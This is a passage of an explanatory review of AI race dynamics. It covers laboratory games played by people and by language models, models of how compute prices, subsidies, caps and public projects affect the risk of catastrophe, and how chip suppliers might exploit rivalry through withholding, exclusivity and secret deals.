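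The opponent's last move is a better predictor. In the main regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds that a participant plays Unsafe next by about 1.8 to 2.4, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 65 to 70 percent of the time. Part of this may come from differences between pairs rather than reactions within them. In the regression planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rise by only about a third, and the effect just misses the usual threshold for significance.

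The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players were Safe in the last round, being one step behind raises the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect is significant in only one of the four main regressions that include race position. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimates reverse, with players who are ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. A real effect of being behind could be hard to see here, because people who like to play Unsafe tend to get ahead.

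These findings about opponents and position come from exploratory analysis, and the researchers caution against reading them as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one.

### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Several are small, cheap models. Each model played only against copies of itself, so the results don't show how a cautious model would do against a reckless one.

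Over the first five rounds, the average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54 percent, close to the human rate of 56 percent. The next table compares five of the models with people and with an evolutionary model of the four strategies.

| Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
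|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor any of these five models show the predicted collapse of Unsafe play at 90 percent. The Gemini models respond to risk in the predicted direction but much less than predicted, and GPT-5-nano is cautious even when Unsafe play would earn both companies more. Claude Opus 5 comes closest at the two ends, with almost always Unsafe play at 10 percent and almost none at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han fit the human data better by assuming that players copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random. The better fit gives the theory little support, because these assumptions add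 noise that moves the predictions towards the middle.

 

People differed from one another far more than copies of a single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of 760 players' races into eleven common patterns, and the human participants showed all eleven. All the Claude Opus 5 races they sorted fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. So a model that matches average human behavior may still represent a group of people poorly.

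The best predictor of the next choice also varied. It was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. Instructions mattered even more, with Unsafe play rising by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when a company's executive was described as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

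It is also uncertain how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about the state of the race after a move and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs.

### Adding companies

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies. If k of N companies play Safe in a round and the rest play Unsafe, the payoffs are

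Safe: 4/D − 1, Unsafe: 1.5 × 4/D, where D = k + 1.5(N − k).

The market stays at 4 however many companies share it, so with more companies, the risk must be higher for mutual safety to be worthwhile, as the third column shows. The same is true in the long races that Han and colleagues model. The last two columns give the share of Unsafe choices by the two language models that played these larger races.

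| Companies | Each earns per round if all are Safe | Maximum risk above which all do better Safe | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 20% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 26% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 33% | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of companies increased. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, small differences mean little. Changing the number of companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so Pham and colleagues don't attribute the differences to group size.

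The most informative comparison would be between races with two companies and races with three. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a company whose only rival always plays Safe has an expected payoff of 59 if it always plays Safe and 48.6 if it always plays Unsafe. With two such rivals, the expected payoffs are about 36 for Safe and 46 for Unsafe, because a win now takes the prize from two companies instead of one. A third company therefore removes the equilibrium in which every company always plays Safe. This agrees with the theoretical result that adding racers widens the range of risks at which unsafe play prevails. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe much more often with three companies (84 percent) than with two (about 55 percent), but the larger races had no matched two-company condition, so the increase may have other causes.

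In the larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84 and 87 percent. When the prompt described the executive as strongly risk-seeking, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, probably because its most reckless copies got ahead.

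### From a £2 prize to labs and states

These experiments can test the mathematical models' assumptions about behaviour. In Gan's model, for example, labs can't respond to each other's progress, but people in the experiment seem to respond to what their rival has just done. If labs do the same, one lab's sprint could lead others to sprint even if it barely changes their chances of winning, and visible restraint might spread too.

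The experiments are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a real race would be. A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds, and nobody else was harmed. The game has no shared hazard, so it can't show whether racers would hold back to avoid a catastrophe that would also hit the losers. Because losers are exempt from setbacks, the game even rewards a player for staying just behind, which wouldn't protect them from a shared hazard. The players also couldn't talk, sign agreements or inspect each other, and they decided alone, whereas labs and governments have boards, advisers and laws.

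Richer games include some of this, but with less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which four teams play two states and two technology companies. In 39 of the sessions, at least some players had expert knowledge of AI. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Teams that fell behind often attacked the leader, which the simpler race doesn't allow. These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, and there was no comparison group.

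Neither race experiment included an outside funder in any treatment. The companies have no budgets, buy nothing and don't pay for the extra speed they get from playing Unsafe, so a supplier would have nothing to sell or withhold. Adding a funder is feasible. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models play six AI developers, a regulator and four types of funder, including venture capital firms and governments. The funders divide fixed pools of money among the developers according to their test scores, market share, press coverage and safety incidents. The simulation studies how to design tests of AI systems rather than a race for a prize, but adding a similar funder to the race game could show whether directing money to the leader makes the companies behind it more reckless or leads them to give up.

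## How outside money and cheaper inputs change what racers do

Racers so far have had either a fixed stock of resources or a fixed price for effort. A government, an investor or a cloud company can change this by giving racers money or by making what they buy cheaper. (What a supplier would want to charge is a separate matter.)

Gifts of money matter most to racers who are short of it, while a lower price changes how much effort every racer buys. In the spending contest, two racers competing for a prize worth 100 spend 25 each. If the price of effort halves, each still spends 25 but gets twice as much effort for it, and their odds stay even. A gift of 10 to each changes nothing if both could already afford to spend 25, because it doesn't increase what they gain from an extra unit of effort. If they had only 15 each before the gift, they would spend all of it on the race.

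### Buying performance and safety

Racers can also buy safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model racers who buy compute (computing power) at a price of c per unit. Each racer uses P units to improve the performance of its AI and S units to make it safer:

performance p = B · P^β

safety s = A · S^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the racer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well the work scales. If α is 0.5, a racer has to quadruple S to double its safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is negative, better performance makes safety easier to achieve. That might happen where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

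Safety s is the odds that a racer causes no disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. A racer's chance of winning, q, is its performance divided by everyone's combined performance. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, the racer's expected payoff is

σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − c · (S + P),

where the prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs the racer d.

This formula assumes that every racer can cause a disaster, whoever wins. If each racer's odds of avoiding one are 4 to 1, two racers have a 64 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and three have a 51 percent chance. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The chance of avoiding one is then 80 percent, however many racers there are.

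### When cheaper compute makes the race safer

For two identical racers in both versions, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is smaller.

This happens because multiplying both S and P by k changes a racer's odds of safety by a factor of k^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the racer doubles S and P. If θ is 2, the factor is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, so odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2.8 to 1. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, and the odds rise to 4.8 to 1. Cheap compute helps in the second case because the extra safety work raises the odds more than the extra performance lowers them.

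Racers don't have to keep the same split between safety and performance when the price changes, though. To see how much this matters, suppose that a disaster costs each of two racers half the value of the prize and that either can cause one. Set A and B so that each racer starts with odds of 9 to 1, which gives an 81 percent chance of no disaster. If the price of compute then halves, the new equilibria are:

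| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety | 2.1 times as much | 1.8 times as much |
| Compute for performance | 1.5 times as much | 2.1 times as much |
| Each racer's odds of safety | 8.5 to 1 | 10.1 to 1 |
| Chance of no disaster | 80.0% | 82.8% |

The effect is in the predicted direction but small. With θ at 2, simply doubling everything would have cut the odds of avoiding a disaster from 9 to 6.4. The racers avoid most of that fall by putting more of the extra compute into safety, because in a disaster they would lose the prize as well as d.

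When θ = α/β, the price of compute drops out of the equations, so cheaper compute doesn't affect safety. The number of identical racers affects how safe the race is, but it doesn't change this threshold.

Nobody knows which side of the threshold real AI development is on. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely. They cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve with size in similar ways, which would favour cheap compute. But they note that researchers have studied how safety scales far less than how performance does. The threshold also depends on α. If safety research gains little from extra compute, for example because it needs scarce researchers more than chips, α/β is low and even a mild trade-off makes cheap compute dangerous.

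The model also assumes that racers divide their compute in the way that serves them best. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by how much safety they get for the cost. A developer that follows habit or public pressure might not shift compute towards safety as the racers in the table do.

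### Cheaper compute for one racer

A supplier or government can also make compute cheaper for only one racer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can bring the chance of avoiding disaster arbitrarily close to 100 percent. The other racers can then hardly compete, so the favoured racer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. A smaller discount may make disaster more likely, because it speeds up the favoured racer while the others can still compete.

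The example with θ = 2 shows both effects. The first racer still pays 1 per unit of compute:

| Price for the second racer | Its chance of winning | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 80.6% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 81.0% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 83.4% |
| 0.0001 | 89% | 89.9% |

A 50 percent discount on compute slightly raises the risk of disaster, and a 90 percent discount only brings it back to its original level. Even at a ten-thousandth of the normal price, the chance of disaster is still 10 percent. With other numbers, the risk would rise more at first or fall back sooner, but a result that holds as the price approaches zero is of little use for predicting the effect of discounts that anyone could afford.

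The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If racers value better AI for its own sake, or want it sooner even without a rival, a racer that is well ahead of the others still has a reason to push performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is not strictly true in that case.

If the discount has to be moderate, it matters who gets it. They compare two racers who differ in one respect, usually by giving one of them compute at half price:

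| How the racers differ | If either racer can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at producing performance | Help the weaker racer if θ is low, the stronger if θ is high enough | Help the stronger racer if θ is above −1 |
| One believes that safety is harder to achieve | No general rule | Help that racer if the beliefs are far enough apart |
| One would lose more in a disaster | Help the other racer if θ is low; at higher θ it depends | Much the same, with some exceptions near θ = 0 |

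Helping the stronger racer widens the gap between the two. If θ is high, this relieves the stronger racer of pressure to skimp on safety. If θ is low, both racers would have invested in safety anyway, and the help mainly leads the weaker one to skimp on safety to keep up. That makes the race more dangerous if the weaker racer can cause a disaster without winning. At very high θ, it is best to help neither racer.

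The last row of the table is the most surprising because it shows that a discount can do more for safety when it goes to the racer that fears disaster less. That racer reacts more strongly to competition. If it falls behind, it cuts safety to catch up, and the more careful racer may not be able to make up for that. If the less fearful racer gets the discount, it can afford more safety, and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

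Helping a racer that believes safety is difficult works better, but only if the difference in beliefs is large. Jensen and colleagues warn that helping a *somewhat* more safety-conscious racer can often be harmful. Their model therefore doesn't support funding one leading lab because it seems a little more careful than its rivals. The warning applies to racers who value safety only because a disaster would make them lose their winnings, and a racer that cared purely about safety would behave differently.

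These claims rest on numerical checks rather than proofs. Because the equations have no simple solution, Jensen and colleagues have a computer adjust each racer's choices in turn until neither wants to change, then check whether each claim holds at many combinations of parameters. They concentrate on two racers who can't enter or leave, and they didn't test discounts that draw a third racer into the race or drive one out.

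### More resources for every firm

The effect of cheaper compute on safety depends on the technology in that model, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources to divide between speed and safety always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, and raises that risk if the number is above it.

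The likely reason is impatience. Speed helps a firm beat its rivals to the prize, but it also brings AGI closer for everyone. A firm that expects to gain from AGI overall wants it sooner, which gives it another reason to hurry. Extra resources weaken this reason by shortening the wait, so the firm shifts toward safety. A firm that expects to lose overall has a reason to go slower, because it benefits from the wait. With more resources, it has less waiting time left to protect, so it holds back less.

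An example much simpler than the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows the change of sign. Firms compete for a prize of 1, each loses 1 if there is a catastrophe, and they discount the future at 10 percent a year. The risk of catastrophe is half the share of resources that the winner put into speed. If they put everything into speed, a poor firm would take ten years on average to reach AGI and a rich firm would take one.

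| Firms | Risk if all are poor | Risk if all are rich | Average wait if poor | Average wait if rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 20.8% | 10.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.4% | 3.7 years | 0.4 years |

The critical size here is three firms, at which a firm that doesn't yet know who will win expects neither to gain nor to lose from AGI. It expects to gain with two firms and to lose with five.

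A cap on compute or funding would therefore slow the race in either case, but with few firms it would also make AGI more dangerous when it came. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Giving the same support while the field is still crowded could raise the risk.

That advice is based only on the risk on arrival. If outsiders, such as governments and university researchers, can use the extra years to prepare, a cap might be worthwhile even with two firms. In the example, it would add nearly ten years and 2.4 percentage points of risk. But a cap on only some racers changes who leads, and the unrestricted ones may gain most of what the others lose.

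A cap may also slow labs less than its size suggests. Labs in Gan's model start out using 45 percent of their compute to serve customers. If a cap halved every lab's compute, Gan's equations imply that labs would move nearly all of that compute into research and progress almost as fast as before. They can do this because the model leaves out revenue from customers. Labs that need that revenue would slow down more, unless investors replaced it.

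### Paying for safe conduct

Money can also come with conditions. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishments and rewards to the two-team version of the imitation model. In a short race where unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, imitation leads teams to be unsafe at any risk below 78 percent, although above 33 percent they would do better if all were safe.

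Some safe teams now punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. Others reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows the team that does it.

A punishment that slows both teams by 0.75 lowers the 78 percent threshold to about 67 percent, and one that stops both teams completely lowers it to 33 percent. Punishment can therefore work even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival. A reward has to speed up the rival more than it slows the giver. One that adds 1 to a safe rival's speed and slows the giver by 0.5 also lowers the threshold to 67 percent. But teams that give rewards always do worse than safe teams that only receive them, so few teams keep giving.

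A drawback of punishment is that it can suppress unsafe teams even when the risk is below 33 percent, where they earn more on average despite their setbacks. This can happen when punishment is strong and takes little from the punisher. Rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that punishment may work better once it is known to be high. This conclusion is again based only on the teams' own payoffs. If a disaster also harms outsiders, suppressing unsafe teams may be right at much lower risks.

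Rivals lose speed when they provide these incentives, whereas an outside funder would spend only money. If its support raised a safe team's speed from 1 to more than 1.5, that team would beat an unsafe rival, and skipping safety would no longer win races. But the race would also end sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

A funder might instead pay for more safety research at every lab. If every lab in Gan's model had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the illustrative risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. The risk would stay high because labs would put the remaining 75 percent of their compute into research, up from 50 percent. If a common rule on speed were added to the same safety share, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

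Making safety research more productive has a similar result. If each month of it yielded a quarter more knowledge and the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a more extreme possibility, in which a breakthrough makes it cheap to align many AI systems but the systems that companies deploy stay as risky as before.

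This offset also limits the benefit of schemes that turn the proceeds of the race into safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund of this kind that uses no public money. Faster safety learning would shrink the "suicide region", in which developers deploy even though they expect a loss. In Gan's model, however, labs would give up part of the added safety to go faster unless the fund also set conditions on speed.

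### A cautious public racer

A government can also fund its own racer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project helps in some circumstances, and UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. But a public project is still an additional racer, and adding racers usually increases the risk.

The example with rich firms gives a rough idea of how these effects compare. Suppose the public project has as many resources as one private firm but puts only 20 percent of them into speed:

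| Private firms | Risk with no entrant | Risk with one more private firm | Risk with a cautious public project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.8% | 25.0% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 28.4% | 29.2% | 27.1% |

The public project lowers the risk in both cases, mainly because it sometimes wins. With five private firms, the share of resources they devote to speed falls only from 56.8 to 56.6 percent. With two, it rises from 42 to 45 percent because they have another rival to beat. By contrast, UChicago Harris describes a public project as encouraging private competitors to behave more cautiously, so that effect must depend on features of the full model that the example lacks.

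There is also a trade-off between caution and influence. The project has an 18 percent chance of winning against two private firms and about 7 percent against five. A government could improve those odds with more money, but it might also be tempted to put more into speed, especially if another country's labs were ahead. The benefit depends on a commitment to caution that lasts even while the project is losing.

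### Whether a funder can see what it pays for

Conditional funding works only if the funder can tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct. Suppose an auditor fails a careless racer with probability a, but also wrongly fails a careful one with probability b. A racer that passes receives a grant of G. Being careful raises its chance of the grant by a − b, so care pays only if

G · (a − b) is at least the cost of being careful.

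Suppose care costs a racer 10 in a race for a prize of 100. If the auditor fails 80 percent of careless racers and 20 percent of careful ones, the grant has to be at least 17 to make care worthwhile. If the auditor fails 55 percent of careless racers and 45 percent of careful ones, the grant has to be at least 100, as much as the prize. Nearly half of all careless racers would then also collect the grant, and they could spend it on compute. The safety grant would work largely as an unconditional subsidy, with the uncertain effects described above.

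Audits are likely to be weak for several reasons. Compute bought for safety research can just as easily be used to train a more capable model, a problem that Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal. Even honest spending is hard to classify. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are difficult to separate from improvements in product quality. A lab might collect a grant for making its chatbot more reliable, which it would have done anyway to please customers, and still neglect the research on catastrophic risks that the funder wanted.

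Paying labs for results rather than for what they spend doesn't solve the problem. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety if careless labs usually avoid one too. Tests before deployment give earlier evidence, but Choi and colleagues treat them as imperfect signals. They also discuss Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who find that taxing developers for the harm they may cause falls short of the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose separate rules for experimentation and public release.

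Private regulators also need an incentive to catch unsafe AI companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay them. A bounty pays regulators for each unsafe company they catch, so it offers them nothing once companies behave well. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator and takes the money back from those that fail to catch an unsafe company. Either scheme needs another institution to monitor the companies, since otherwise nobody would know which unsafe ones the regulators had missed.

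Some auditing of the leading labs may now begin. Gan describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also doesn't require the companies to publish the auditors' findings, so a funder that wanted to make its money conditional on safety would have to negotiate its own access to them.

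## How a supplier chooses between rival racers

A government might subsidise compute to make a race safer, but a company that sells compute mainly wants to make money. Unlike most sellers, it can take advantage of rivalry among its customers. *Supplier arbitrage* is a supplier's use of that rivalry to raise its price or win concessions, including by serving both sides.

### Selling to one racer or to neither

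A racer that buys a scarce input also keeps it from its rivals. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, work out how much a seller can earn when buyers care about keeping a good from others. Their seller has one indivisible good, and a buyer who misses out suffers a loss that depends on who gets it. Buyers can refuse any offer, but refusing doesn't protect them from that loss.

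Suppose a supply of chips is worth 10 to either of two racers, A and B, and a racer loses L if its rival gets the chips. The supplier tells A that B will get them if A refuses to buy. A must then choose between gaining 10 and losing L, so it will pay up to 10 + L. The supplier can also offer to keep the chips from both racers if both pay and, if one refuses, to sell them to the other. Each racer will then pay up to L.

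| L | Supplier earns by selling to one | Supplier earns by selling to neither |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 16 |
| 12 | 22 | 24 |

The supplier earns more by selling if L is below 10 and by withholding if L is above 10. Jehiel and colleagues prove that no scheme buyers are free to refuse would earn it more, provided it knows what everyone stands to gain and lose. It therefore sells only when the buyer gains more than the rival loses, which is also the best rule for the two racers together. But the racers get none of the benefit. If L is 12, each ends up 12 worse off whatever the supplier does: either one pays 22 for chips worth 10 and the other loses 12, or each pays 12 for the supplier to sell to neither. The supplier doesn't take into account harm to anyone other than the racers.

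A third racer makes withholding more attractive, because a sale now hurts two rivals. With L at 8, the supplier could still sell to one racer for 18, but the three racers would together pay it 24 to sell to none. With n racers, withholding earns more than selling to one when L exceeds 10/(n − 1). This assumes that L stays the same as the field grows, though each racer may have less to lose in a larger field.

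Jehiel and colleagues had in mind the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling nuclear weapons, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of its debt. The case fits the model only loosely because Ukraine had another reason to disarm. One estimate put the cost of keeping a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year.

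A leading researcher may be the closest thing in AI to a single indivisible good, since they can work for only one lab at a time. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) mentions sought-after professionals as one application of the same framework. A lab might offer a researcher more than their work is worth to the lab, to keep them from joining a rival.

Suppliers usually don't know what each racer would gain or how much harm it would do. Jehiel and colleagues solve an example with two buyers, each of whom privately knows its own value for the good and the harm it would cause the other. Both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller earns the most by selling only when a buyer's value is above 0.75, so it withholds the good 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if a sale harmed nobody. The seller also collects one eighth from buyers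 who never get the good.

The seller in this example can't tell a harmful buyer from a harmless one, because the harm a buyer would do to others doesn't change what the good is worth to that buyer, so no price can reveal it. The seller has to go by the average harm, and a buyer with a value of 0.8 gets the good even if it would do harm of 1. A chip company's prices could likewise reveal how much each lab wants chips, but not how dangerous each lab would be with them.

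### Promises the supplier has to keep

The supplier can collect payment for withholding its chips only if the racers believe both its threat to sell and its promise not to sell if paid. The threat is easy to believe because B will still give up to 10 for the chips if A refuses to pay. The promise is harder to believe because, after both racers have paid, the supplier still has chips that either would buy. If they expect it to sell anyway, they won't pay for withholding, and its best option when L is 12 is to sell to one of them for 22.

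The supplier loses only 2 by being untrustworthy, but one racer now has the chips. Ukraine could make its promise credible by destroying the missiles. A chip company that destroyed its stock could make more chips, so to make its promise credible it would have to limit its factories or accept a penalty for selling.

Both racers could also refuse to pay, and if no sale followed, neither would lose anything. Jehiel and colleagues show that such a boycott is unstable if the racers can't pay each other, because either could break it and buy the chips for slightly less than 10. If they can pay each other, then for any given scheme of the supplier's, they can find an agreement that is better for both, unless one of them values the chips very highly. But a supplier that foresees a particular agreement can design an offer that tempts some members to leave it.

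### When the racers make the offers

A small supplier may not be able to dictate terms to large racers. Economists call it *common agency* when several parties separately try to influence one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) shows that whatever the parties get the agent to do, they get it done at the lowest possible combined cost.

In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston let each bidder offer a list of payments, one for each action the seller might take. The seller chooses the action that brings the highest total payment. They focus on "truthful" offers, which reflect how much more a bidder values one action than another. With two bidders, each then pays the amount by which its presence makes the other worse off.

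In the chip example with L at 8, A gets the chips and pays 18, because B loses 8 instead of gaining 10. With L at 12, the supplier sells to neither. Each racer pays 10 to prevent the other from gaining 10, so the supplier earns 20 instead of the 24 it could get by setting the terms itself. If L were 50, the supplier could get 100 by setting the terms, but it would still earn only 20 otherwise, because a racer that makes its own offer only has to match what its rival would gain, however much it would lose from a sale to that rival.

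With three racers and L at 8, truthful offers also lead the supplier to withhold. Any two racers must together offer enough to match the third racer's possible gain of 10. If all three pay the same amount, each pays 5 and the supplier earns 15, less than the 18 it would get from two racers. Having more racers can therefore reduce a supplier's income when the racers make the offers.

Racers don't always make offers for every option. Suppose L is 12 and each racer bids for the chips but offers nothing for withholding them. The supplier then sells for 22 and each racer ends up 12 worse off, whereas with truthful offers each would be only 10 worse off. Neither can correct this alone, because stopping the sale would mean matching the whole 22. Bernheim and Whinston find that outcomes like this aren't stable if the bidders can talk to each other, even without binding promises. Labs that only bid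 for chips might therefore cause a sale that both would rather have paid to prevent.

### Supplying both racers

Chips and computing time are divisible, so a supplier can sell them to every racer. In *War profiteering*, Vesperoni (2014) models a dealer who offers each of two sides in a conflict a quantity of weapons at a set price. Each side can accept or reject its offer, and the dealer can't make one side's offer depend on the other's answer. If the two sides' shares of the prize always add up to the whole prize, the dealer sells to both sides whenever the cost of supplying weapons is low enough for it to sell any.

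The ratio contest shows why. Suppose two racers compete for a prize of 100, each with 1 unit of compute, and a supplier can sell each of them 3 more. If only A buys, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 30 to it. If both buy, their chances stay at 50 percent, but each still pays 30 because its chance would fall to 20 percent without the extra compute. The supplier therefore earns 60.

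A supplier that can use the threats described earlier can charge A 60 for exclusive supply, because A wins 80 percent of the time if it buys and 20 percent of the time if B gets the compute instead. Alternatively, the supplier can charge each racer 30 to sell to neither.

A shared hazard changes these sums. Suppose that each racer the supplier serves adds to the danger, at an expected cost of 5 to both racers. The supplier's revenue, before its own costs, is:

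| Racers served | No threats, no hazard | No threats, hazard | Threats, no hazard | Threats, hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| One | 30 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

A supplier that can't make threats sells to both racers, with or without the hazard. Each sale raises the two racers' combined expected losses by 10, but the buyer deducts only its own 5 from what it will pay.

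If the supplier can threaten to sell to a racer's rival, the hazard reverses the order. It makes the racers fear that sale even more, so they pay the most when the supplier agrees to sell to no one. Without a hazard, revenue is the same in all three cases, but withholding the chips saves the cost of making them. In this example, a supplier that can make threats leaves the race safer than one that sells to anyone who will pay, as long as the racers trust it not to sell afterwards.

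The dealer in Vesperoni's model sometimes serves only one buyer. In some versions, a third party has its own weapons and the two buyers can win nothing without the dealer. The dealer then serves both if extra weapons bring diminishing returns, and only one if they bring increasing returns. This resembles two labs that depend on one chip company while a third racer has its own supply. The dealer also serves only one buyer in a case where more weapons reduce the total that the two buyers can share. Racers who take a serious shared hazard into account could face a similar loss, since a catastrophe would leave less to win.

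### Secret deals and exclusivity

A won't pay 60 for exclusive supply unless it believes B will go without. In the example without a hazard, the supplier could sell the same amount to B for 30 after A has paid. A's chance of winning would then fall back to 50 percent. A racer that expects this will pay no more than 30.

*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) describes the same temptation for a monopoly supplier whose customers compete to sell a product to consumers. Suppose consumers pay 120 − Q per unit when the two firms together sell Q, and production costs nothing. The firms' combined revenue is highest, at 3,600, if each sells 30 units, and the supplier could charge each firm 1,800. But if it secretly sold one firm 45 units, that firm's revenue would rise by 225 to 2,025, while the other's would fall by 450 to 1,350. Both firms foresee this, so neither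 will pay 1,800.

If each firm assumes that a surprising offer is no evidence of what the supplier has offered its rival, they end up with 40 units each and the supplier earns 3,200, or 89 percent of the maximum. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) shows that the problem grows with the number of buyers. In this example, the supplier would earn 75 percent of the maximum with three buyers, 56 percent with five and 33 percent with ten. A supplier with many customers therefore has more to gain from a believable promise of exclusivity, at least if those customers compete away each other's profits. That condition fits labs selling similar chatbots better than states competing for power.

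Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001), in *Vertical Foreclosure in Experimental Markets*, tested the theory with people playing the supplier and buyers. Suppliers restricted output more easily when their contracts were public or they had merged with a buyer. Rey and Tirole call the support partial because secrecy often, but not always, led to higher output. Participants also differed widely in what they assumed about offers they couldn't see.

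A contract may not be enough to make a supplier's promise of exclusivity believable. Hart and Tirole note that the buyer would have trouble monitoring shipments to others, and that outside customers could pass the goods on to its rival. Courts have also been hostile to exclusive contracts that shut out competitors. Rey and Tirole list other ways to make the promise believable, such as a large penalty if the rival receives more, a reputation built over many deals, or a visible limit on the supplier's capacity.

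A merger with one racer removes the temptation more thoroughly, because the supplier then loses when it helps that racer's rival. An investor with a partial stake has the same motive, but weaker. One merger can set off others, though. If supplies are scarce and one supplier reserves its output for its partner, the racer left out may give up, and the remaining suppliers would lose a customer. Hart and Tirole find that a second supplier may merge with that racer to keep it going. A market with independent suppliers could then split into rival blocs.

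Rules that require a supplier to offer every buyer the same terms can make its promise to limit total sales believable, because it can no longer make a side deal to sell one of them more. Rey and Tirole regard this as a drawback, since consumers pay more. In a race with a shared hazard, however, a smaller total supply of compute might be an advantage.

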